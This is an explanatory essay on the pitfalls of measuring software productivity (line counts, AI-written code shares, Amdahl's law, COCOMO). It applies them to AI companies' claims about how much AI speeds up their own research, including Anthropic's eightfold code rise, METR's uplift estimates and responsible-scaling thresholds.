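# What software productivity measurement teaches about measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

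## What is being measured when a company says AI speeds up its research?

Software productivity is how much useful software people produce for the work they put in. Companies have tried to measure it for decades by counting lines of code, features and releases, and by surveying developers. More recently, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish similar figures about themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how much code its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports how many hours its AI agents work. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Both companies offer these figures as evidence that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. The far end of that process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.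 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point but is moving towards it.

### Productivity without a unit

Productivity is output divided by input. A bakery that makes 400 loaves with 20 hours of labour has a productivity of 20 loaves an hour. If a new oven raises that to 30, the gain is easy to measure because it is clear what counts as a loaf.

Programming has no standard unit of output. Two programs can do the same job for the user in a hundred lines or in a thousand, and the shorter one is often better. Programmers also rarely make the same thing twice, because copying a finished program takes almost no effort. Most of their hours go into something new, with no earlier copy to compare it with.

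The software engineers Kent Beck and Gergely Orosz contrast this with sales. In a meeting that Beck recalls, a sales manager reported $520,000 of sales against a target of $600,000 and could break the shortfall down by salesperson. The engineering manager reported that the team had shipped a feature and was slightly behind on some maintenance. Beck and Orosz also compare a change to a configuration setting that saves $2 million a year with five months of engineering that saves $500,000 a year. The five-month project looks far more productive on any count of code, even though it saves only a quarter as much.

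The input side of the ratio used to be the easy part to measure because it was mostly people's time, but AI adds the cost of computing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model) at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. Output per researcher can therefore rise while output per dollar stays flat or falls. A company with plenty of money and few good researchers may be happy with that trade, but higher output per researcher doesn't show that the company is getting more for what it puts in.

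### From effort to impact

Beck and Orosz describe software work as a sequence of effort, output, outcome and impact. Effort is the work itself, such as planning and coding. Output is what the work produces, such as the feature, the code and the design documents. Outcome is the change in how customers behave, and impact is the value that flows back to the company. In their example, a team builds a feature to help new users get started. If new users then get stuck less often, that is the outcome, and the revenue and referrals that follow are the impact.

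Machine learning research fits the same chain, though less neatly. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if the company first removed near-duplicate pages from its training text. The effort is a week of writing a filter and training small models with and without it. The output is the filter, the results of those runs and a memo. The outcome comes when the team training the next large model adopts the filter and the model reaches the same quality with less computation. The impact is what a better or cheaper model is worth to the company. The chain is harder to apply when the filter makes no difference. The memo may still save three colleagues from trying the same idea, which is a real outcome, but a count of merged code won't include it.

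Choosing where on this chain to measure involves a trade-off. Beck and Orosz argue that effort and output are the easiest to count and to credit to a person, but that counting them is also the most likely to distort behaviour. Measuring profit, at the other end, keeps everyone working toward the same goal, but it is nearly impossible to work out how much each person contributed to it.

Most of the figures that AI companies publish about their own staff are activity measures, which are easy to collect. They count work done or things produced, but not the value of either. OpenAI reports, for example, that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, taking a workday as eight hours. This figure measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. OpenAI acknowledges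 that the amount of code its teams generate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. People who gain from a higher number find ways to raise it, even if what it measures does not rise. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for how many lines of code they write, which removes one incentive to inflate the count. But the company still has its own interest in the number, since investors, customers and regulators read it.

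### What AI researchers do all day

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which for large ones involves spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which gives them new ideas. Many experiments consist of training or testing a model, so they use compute, meaning time on specialised chips, and every company has a limited supply of it.

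OpenAI uses a finer division, developed by the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The company sorted the text its coding agents produced in 2026 by the kind of work it was for. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. A decision about what to try next takes very few words, so planning would look small in a count of text even if agents were making many such decisions. There is other evidence for this finding, though. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in choosing what to aim for.

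So AI help is uneven across the stages, and a figure taken from the coding stage says little by itself about the rest.

### Four quantities that sound alike

Claims that AI makes research "several times faster" can refer to at least four different things.

Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where the company would normally have expected two to three days of work. With eight-hour days, that is a task speedup of eight to twelve. The same source also reports how much faster a program runs after Claude has optimized it, which is easy to mistake for a task speedup but doesn't measure how quickly Claude did the work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that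 trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold gain in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a real-world training speedup.

An output multiple is the ratio of a counted output in one period to the same output in an earlier period. The best-known case is Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

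Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, across all their work and not only coding. Companies can't measure this from logs, so they ask their researchers to estimate it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

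Overall research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's AI progress, with compute and other inputs taken into account. Estimating it requires a scale for measuring progress and a judgement about how fast the company would have moved without AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's progress at around twice the pace of a year earlier. METR still had to judge separately how much of that change was due to AI.

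An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Ana is a researcher who works 180 hours a month. Without AI, each of her experiments takes 30 hours: 12 to write the code, and 18 to choose the question, watch the run and interpret the result. She finishes six experiments a month and merges 400 lines of code for each, or 2,400 lines. With AI, she writes the code for an experiment in two hours, a task speedup of 6. The other work still takes 18 hours, so each experiment takes 20 hours and she finishes nine a month. If the nine are as useful on average as the six were, her researcher uplift is 1.5. Her AI-assisted code takes 800 lines to do what 400 did before, so she merges 7,200 lines a month and her output multiple is 3.

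Suppose all of Ana's colleagues gain as much as she does. An idea improves the company's next model only after a large-scale test, and the company has the compute for ten such tests a month. Its researchers used to produce eight ideas worth testing each month. Now they produce twelve, and the company tests ten. If progress is proportional to the number of large tests, overall research acceleration is 10/8, or 1.25. A spokesperson could correctly report 6, 3, 1.5 or 1.25 for Ana's month, depending on what is being measured.

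The gap between 6 and 1.5 follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Coding took 40 per cent of Ana's time and became 6 times faster, so *p* is 0.4, *s* is 6 and her overall speedup is 1.5. Even if coding took no time at all, her overall speedup would be only about 1.67. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because engineers now push so much code.

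The example assumes that Ana keeps doing the same kind of work, but real researchers change what they work on. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic lists it among the work that would not have happened without AI. Crediting AI with four years of labour seems too generous, because nobody was going to spend four years on the fixes, but crediting it with nothing is also wrong, because they did reduce the errors. A speed ratio can't determine how much the fixes were worth.

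### Why the definitions matter for policy

Anthropic has written one of these quantities into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

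For Anthropic's acceleration case to apply, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress of aggregate AI capabilities. The doubling is relative to both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that continuing the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

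Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets from the same compute) each triple, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years multiply to 81, so a doubled rate means a factor of about 81 in a single year. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three baseline years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

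Anthropic made that clarification only in April 2026, in version 3.1 of the policy. Version 3.0, from February, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity. Anthropic (2026) says in its change log that it means progress. In the terms used above, the threshold concerns overall research acceleration, so neither eight times as much code nor a fourfold self-estimate can show that Anthropic has reached it.

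The company does not have to stop when it meets the threshold. Its plans for that point include logging all critical AI-development activity, using AI to search the logs for security threats, doing ambitious security research, and systematically checking how its models behave. If it publishes a risk report on such models with significant redactions, it must also get an outside review of the report. The stricter measures on its list are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

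METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the threshold as an early warning and finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The words "observe or expect" allow this, but the determination then rests partly on a forecast.

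OpenAI wants the law to require this kind of measurement. In *Research acceleration* it argues that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal for US federal law, gives some details. Developers would evaluate the risks of such progress, publish how they track it, and share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. Certified outside assessors would check those measurements periodically. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says that voluntary commitments are not enough for AI-accelerated development. But it concedes in the June proposal that policymakers currently lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement. OpenAI does not say which quantity companies should report,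 and proposes that the federal centre develop the methods with developers, academics and security agencies.

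## Why do lines of code mislead as a measure of programming?

Programmers write software as text, so the simplest way to measure their output is to count the lines. Companies have done this since the 1960s, and Anthropic's figures for merged code are also line counts. Line counts are popular because they are easy to collect. A short script can count every line each engineer has added, going back years. But people who count lines don't always agree on what a line is.

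### Physical and logical lines

A physical line is a line of text that ends where the programmer pressed return. A logical line, or logical statement, is one complete instruction, however the programmer laid it out. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman illustrates the difference with a loop in the programming language C that prints "hello" a hundred times. A programmer can fit the loop on one physical line, or spread it over four by giving each bracket its own line. It has two logical lines either way, one for the loop and one for the printing.

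Logical counts ignore layout, but they need rules for each language about where an instruction begins and ends. In *Software Size Measurement*, a report for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Park (1992) describes asking two audiences how many logical statements are in "if A then B else C". The answers ranged from one to four. He also asked for the number of physical lines in a short program that prints a temperature conversion table. Those answers ranged from one to nine, although one audience was a users' group for a single cost model, whose members presumably shared a definition.

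Park traced the disagreement over physical lines to what people thought should count. Some programs contain blank lines, comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores), code generated by another program, and dead code that never runs. A checklist can settle whether to count each of these. Without one, two companies that each report a million lines may have counted different things. Park recommended that organisations start by counting physical lines, after a formatting tool has put all the code into one standard layout.

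### Deletion, design and padding

In early 1982, Apple was pushing to finish the software for the Lisa, a personal computer, and some managers decided to track how much code each engineer wrote. Every Friday, engineers had to submit a form with a field for the number of lines, the Apple programmer Andy Hertzfeld recalls in a passage reprinted in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012). *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010) recounts how Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics library, filled in the form after spending the week rewriting one part of the library. The new version ran six times faster and was 2,000 lines shorter, so he reported minus 2,000 lines. His managers soon stopped trying to get the form from him.

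Counting only added lines would have avoided Atkinson's negative number, but it would also have treated every rewrite as new output. Atkinson believed that getting software right meant rewriting it from scratch at least five times. The net count for those rewrites would be roughly zero, and neither count would reflect that the program became six times faster.

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) complained that paying attention to lines per month "encourages the writing of insipid code". His main point, though, was that the industry counted lines as "lines produced" when it should have counted them as "lines spent". Someone has to read, test and maintain every line, so if two programs do the same job, the shorter one usually takes less work. There are exceptions, such as a C fragment in Park that packs two nested loops into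 a single line. Most people would accept a few more lines to make it readable.

A line count also leaves out most of the work done before anyone types. A single debugging flag caused the mass crash in Anthropic's training jobs. Finding the cause would normally have taken days, but the flag would take up one line at most. Programmers also spend hours working out what a program should do and how its parts should fit together, and when this goes well, the program often ends up smaller.

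Programmers can easily inflate a line count by copying a block of code instead of reusing it, or by leaving dead code in place. Changing the layout also works. Park shows a fragment of a search program that has nine logical statements but takes 10 physical lines in one style and 15 in another, a 50 per cent increase in measured output.

Until recently, people had to type extra code themselves to inflate a line count. AI agents remove that effort, and their long-winded code can inflate the count even when nobody intends to cheat. Engineering Enablement's *AI and productivity* (2025) summarises a discussion in which researchers from Microsoft, Google and GitHub singled out lines of code as a bad measure of what AI contributes.

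### Why better languages look worse

Lines of code mislead most damagingly when a company adopts a better programming language, even if nobody pads their code, everyone agrees on definitions, and the company measures everything correctly.

Assembly language specifies a processor's individual operations. A high-level language lets the programmer write one line where assembly might need five. Suppose a company could build the same program in either language, and both versions would need five person-months of work other than coding, such as agreeing on requirements, designing the program and writing documentation. Suppose also that programmers write 1,000 lines a month in both languages.

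| | Assembly | High-level language |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Work other than coding | 5 months | 5 months |
| Coding | 10 months | 2 months |
| Total | 15 months | 7 months |
| Lines per month | 667 | 286 |

The high-level project takes less than half the time and scores less than half as well. The arithmetic is simple. If a program has *L* lines, the other work takes *F* months and programmers write *r* lines a month, then

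lines per month = *L* / (*F* + *L*/*r*).

*F* doesn't shrink when the program does, so a shorter program spreads it over fewer lines and scores lower. The score rises towards *r*, here 1,000, as the program gets longer, whether or not the extra lines do anything.

Capers Jones, a software measurement specialist, spent much of his career warning against measuring productivity in lines of code. His *Software Quality Metrics* (2012) compares ten versions of the same telephone switching system, each in a different language. The assembly version took about 782 staff-months, at 480 lines per staff-month. The version in Smalltalk, a much higher-level language, took only about 195 staff-months, but at 162 lines per staff-month. Jones says the comparison comes from a consulting job at a telecommunications company where developers wanted to adopt newer languages. Management resisted because the company's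 own line counts made the old languages look more productive.

*Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) shows the same reversal in a smaller example, where a project takes 28 weeks with 5,000 lines of assembly and 20 weeks with 1,500 lines of C. The assembly programmer scores 714 lines a month and the C programmer 300. Using C shortens two of the project's five phases and leaves the other three unchanged.

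Lines of code can distort measures of quality in the same way. In another of Jones's examples, a program takes 2,000 lines in C and 1,000 in Java. The C version has 65 defects and the Java version 50, counting mistakes in the requirements and design as well as in the code. Per thousand lines, that is 32.5 defects for C and 50 for Java, so the version with fewer defects looks worse.

Jones calls using line counts for economic analysis "professional malpractice", but he accepts them for narrower purposes such as measuring coding speed or how much of a program the tests cover. The paradox arises whenever part of the work stays fixed while the number of lines changes, so it doesn't depend on his consulting data, which would be hard for an outsider to check.

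AI can reverse the paradox by raising the score without making the team more productive. Suppose the team in the right-hand column starts using an AI assistant that writes 4,000 lines to do what 2,000 did, but coding still takes two months because people have to check the extra code. The team's score doubles from 286 to 571 lines a month, although the program does the same thing and takes just as long to finish.

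### What line counts can predict

Line counts have survived all this partly because they are useful for estimating how much work a large project will take. The best-known method is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, give its general form as

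PM = *A* × Size^*B* × EM.

PM is the effort in person-months, and Size is the length of the program, usually in thousands of lines. *A* is a constant fitted to past projects. The exponent *B* sets how quickly effort grows with size. When *B* is above 1, doubling the length of a program more than doubles the work. EM stands for effort multipliers, which adjust the estimate for things like staff ability and how reliable the software has to be.

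The basic version of COCOMO drops the multipliers and sorts projects into three kinds. A lecture handout, *Constructive Cost Model*, estimates the effort for a program of 200,000 lines. For the simplest kind of project, stable and with little innovation, *A* is 2.4 and *B* is 1.05, which gives 626 person-months. For the middle kind, they are 3.0 and 1.12, which gives 1,133. For complex projects under severe constraints, they are 3.6 and 1.20, which gives about 2,080. The estimate more than triples for the same number of lines, so comparing line counts makes sense only among projects of the same kind.

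Within those limits, the method works tolerably well. Boehm and Valerdi report that COCOMO II, the version developed from 1995, estimated effort to within 30 per cent of the actual figure for three-quarters of 161 projects. They had fitted the model to these same projects, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Anyone using the model also has to guess a program's length before it is written, which Boehm and Valerdi call a major challenge.

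Success at this scale doesn't carry over to comparing teams or individuals. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* reproduces figures from the software writer Steve McConnell, in which output on projects of 10,000 lines ranges from 2,000 to 25,000 lines a year. The COCOMO average is 3,200 for projects of that size and 1,600 for projects of ten million lines. If a team's annual count halves, the cause could be a bad year or a much bigger project.

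COCOMO doesn't really contradict Dijkstra, either. It uses lines of code to predict the effort a program will take, so it treats them as something spent, as he wanted. The formula implies that a longer program takes more person-months, but not that it is worth more.

The constants also go out of date. Boehm and Valerdi write that in the 1980s, people in the field hoped their estimates of software projects would become steadily more accurate, as astronomers' models of the planets had. But the industry kept changing how it built software. When programmers began to reuse large components, for example, estimates got worse until researchers refitted the models. Coding agents look like another such change. If an agent can write 10,000 lines in an afternoon, a constant fitted to human programmers can't convert those lines into months of work.

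### The share of code written by AI

AI companies now also report the percentage of their code that AI wrote. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Yet Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more.

The two figures measure different things. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches the shared codebase. The lower figure covers only merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and its attribution system has gaps. Some of the remaining merged lines come from ordinary programs that generate code, not from people.

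The share of code written by AI depends on which lines are counted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, of which an AI agent wrote 800, people wrote 100 and a conventional code generator produced 100. The AI share is 80 per cent. If the team excludes the generator's lines because nobody would have written them by hand, the share is 89 per cent. If the agent also wrote 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts that week, counting those along with all the merged lines makes the share 90 per cent.

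Other definitions change the number further. Some tools suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and a company can count every accepted suggestion, even one the programmer rewrites a minute later. Surveys rely on respondents' memory and judgement. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025, but each had to decide what "significantly" meant.

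The latest figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, is that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75 per cent of new code at Google. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure in April 2026 and said it had been 50 per cent the previous autumn. We can't tell from Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 80 which company relies more on AI, because they may not be counting the same code.

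Even a consistently measured share of AI-written code would not by itself measure speed. Two teams might each have merged 1,000 lines a month before they had AI. With AI, the first team still writes 1,000 lines a month by hand, and its agents add 4,000 more. The second still merges 1,000 lines in total, but agents write 800 of them. Both report an AI share of 80 per cent, although the first team merges five times as many lines as before and the second merges no more. The second team may not have saved any time either, if its engineers spend as long instructing and checking the agents as they once spent typing.

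Amdahl's law limits the gain as well. Engineering Enablement reports that many developers write code for only about one day a week. If AI did all of that coding and developers spent no time on instructions or review, the AI share of their code would be 100 per cent, but they would finish their work only 1.25 times as fast.

Compilers, the programs that translate high-level languages into instructions for the processor, are an older precedent. They took over nearly all the writing of those instructions decades ago, and how much time they saved depended on the language people wrote in. In Jones's comparison, the telephone system took about 461 staff-months in C and 216 in Objective-C. A compiler writes the processor's instructions in both cases, so the "machine-written share" is about the same, but the C version took more than twice as much work.

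Chan and colleagues reasonably cite Google's earlier figure of 50 per cent as evidence of how widely developers have adopted AI tools. As adoption nears completion, the figure stops being useful even for that, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent however much the tools improve. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Pichai said the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

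## How much faster is research when engineers merge eight times as much code?

Unlike the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code merged per person shows how output changes over time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that lines merged per engineer per day had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. By the second quarter of 2026, the count was about eight times its old level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but doesn't estimate by how much.

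In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise to estimate researcher uplift. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the reasoning.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's article compares today's engineers with those of 2021–2025 in its introduction, but with those of 2024 in its body. Because the count was flat until 2025, the 2024 baseline is about the same as Kwa's, which covers 2021–2024. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so eight times that baseline would be a larger increase.

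Anthropic also attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa reads the chart as showing a mean, calculated by dividing all the merged lines by the number of active contributors. If nine engineers in a team of ten triple their output and the tenth increases theirs 53-fold, the mean rises eightfold but the typical engineer's output only triples.

An active contributor is anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months, so the mean also depends on who counts as one. It would rise if people who rarely code stopped altogether, and it would probably fall if salespeople started coding. Kwa doubts that such changes explain much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) supports this view, since it found that the same employees' output rose over time as they adopted new AI tools. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*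 (2026), reports that 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code afterwards than 74 who had not. However, the timing of adoption was not random, and engineers with a lot of code to write may have adopted agents first.

### From code to research

Economists use a production function to describe how several inputs combine into one output. Kwa starts with the most common one, called Cobb-Douglas, and gives it two inputs: code, and everything else a researcher produces, such as plans and interpretations of results. Research output is then

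*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*).

*C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median answer when people were asked what value was reasonable.

Suppose AI speeds up coding and nothing else. An hour of coding now produces more code, but each extra line is worth less because there is already so much of it. In a Cobb-Douglas function these two effects cancel exactly, so a researcher who wants to get the most done keeps spending half the time on coding. The amount of other work therefore stays the same while the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, and researcher uplift is

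*U* = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The result depends heavily on *β*. If researchers used to spend 60 per cent of their time coding, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 3.5. At 40 per cent the uplift is 2.3, and at a third it is exactly 2. Engineering Enablement reports that many developers spend one day a week coding, which would give an uplift of only 1.5. Kwa keeps *β* at 0.5 for simplicity and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

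Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with the other half of the job. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### When code can't replace other work

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes can't make up for a shortage of right ones. It is 1 in Cobb-Douglas, and higher for inputs that replace each other easily, such as butter and margarine.

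Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general function that allows any constant elasticity. If *g* is the number of times faster an hour of coding has become, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

Anthropic hasn't published *g*. But the rise in code output depends on both the speed of coding and the hours people give to it, and Kwa shows that the quantities satisfy

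*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

With *M* fixed at 8 and *β* at 0.5, each choice of *σ* leaves only one possible coding speedup and one possible uplift.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Coding speedup per hour (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

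The coding speedup varies enormously across the table, but the uplift hardly changes. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains this by two opposing effects. When code and other work are complements, people shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become much more than eight times faster to produce eight times the code. But the extra code is worth less when other work is scarce. When the two are substitutes, people spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold rise. The speedup must therefore be less than eightfold, but each bit of it is worth more.

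The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence of the number eight. For elasticities close to 1, the change in ln *U* for each unit of *σ* is roughly

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*],

which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. For a smaller rise in code the elasticity matters somewhat more.

This is why Kwa prefers to start from code output rather than coding speed. If we knew only that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5. Knowing that output rose eightfold narrows the range to between 2.75 and 2.91, because output also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

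At an elasticity of zero, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. The formula for *U* then becomes Amdahl's law, with *β* as the share of the work that gets faster and *g* as the speedup. However fast coding becomes for Ana, the invented researcher, she has no use for more code than her experiments require, so her code output can rise only as much as her research does. With *β* at 0.5, both can at most double, even if coding takes no time at all. Code output could rise eightfold only if researchers had spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding before AI.

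Kwa concludes that strict Amdahl's law can't describe Anthropic. Elasticities much below 0.5 also look unlikely, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17 per cent of people's time. Some independent evidence on the speedup comes from METR (2026), which in February examined 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. A speedup of 13 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. The transcripts date from January, before the second-quarter models, so later speedups may be larger. But people tend to give agents tasks agents are good at, so coding as a whole probably speeds up less.

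The only observation is that the average contributor merged eight times as many lines. Kwa assumed that coding took half of people's time, that a new line is worth as much as an old one apart from the diminishing returns in the formula, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If the last two assumptions are wrong, the case against Amdahl's law also fails, because people can merge code that their research doesn't need.

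### More lines for the same job

AI-written code may be longer. Kwa's best numbers came from METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. Among the ten developers who completed both kinds of task, tasks done with AI added about 1.83 times as many lines as tasks done without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate "sketchy", and the trial used much older models.

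If Anthropic's verbosity factor is 1.83, its engineers merge about 4.4 times as much real code as before, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.1. The ends of the factor's interval give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8. The uplift is less than 2 whenever the verbosity factor is more than 2.

Commenters on Kwa's analysis disagreed about the size of the factor. One put it at 1.25 to 1.66 for ordinary code with its documentation, and at 1.5 to 2 when including instruction files for agents and low-quality tests that nobody would have written by hand. That commenter expected the problem to be worse in research code, because people tidy production code more carefully. Another thought anything from 1.25 to 2.5 was possible, and suggested an easy test, which is to have AI delete as many useless lines as it can from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the code does,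 and compare how much each sample shrinks.

Kwa has another reason to think that verbosity can't account for much more than a factor of two. The chart shows Anthropic's output at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second. Kwa argues that AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, and that later models are not much more verbose. If so, the rise from 2.5 to 8.0 is mostly real code. Even if verbosity explained the entire increase up to 2.5, a factor of 3.2 would remain, which gives an uplift of 1.8.

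This is a good argument, but its premise about later models is anecdotal. Kwa also concedes that the code could get more bloated as agents get faster, because people no longer have time to read it. The Korean summary of the employment study partly supports Kwa, since it reports that commits per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. A commit is a saved batch of changes, so longer code doesn't increase the number of commits unless agents also save their work in smaller batches.

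### Code that nobody would have written before

People also do work they used to skip, because AI has made it quick. Kwa reports that METR staff have built a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and a web page for watching long agent runs, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa cites Tom Cunningham's name for such luxuries, "Cadillac tasks". The time AI saves on them is much larger than the value they add.

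In 2025, before Anthropic's figure appeared, Ryan Greenblatt guessed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers' productivity would probably rise less than twofold, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". A reader found this surprising because the measure counted only code committed to relevant repositories. Anthropic's count similarly leaves out scripts that nobody merges, but how well that excludes low-value code depends on the company's standards for what to merge.

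Evidence from other programmers suggests that much of the extra work never reaches users. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* showing that coders created or edited almost 300 per cent more files, but submitted only 150 per cent more work for review and produced 30 per cent more full software releases, with no increase in downloads. A release can contain any number of changes, so the 30 per cent probably understates the gain. Still, Anthropic counts lines of code after review but before anyone has benefited from them.

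Kwa's formula already assigns less value to each additional line of code as output rises, so low-value code doesn't by itself refute the estimate. In the Cobb-Douglas case, once output has risen eightfold, one more line is worth only about 35 per cent of what it was worth before AI. The estimate is too high only if the new code is worth less than the formula implies.

The code must also have some minimum value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Suppose AI makes an optional task 25 times faster, so that an hour's work takes about two and a half minutes. Someone who does the task must think it worth at least as much as the core code they could have written by hand in those minutes, which is 4 per cent of what they could have written in the hour. That is a very low minimum, although Kwa reports that most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such tasks, which makes theirs higher.

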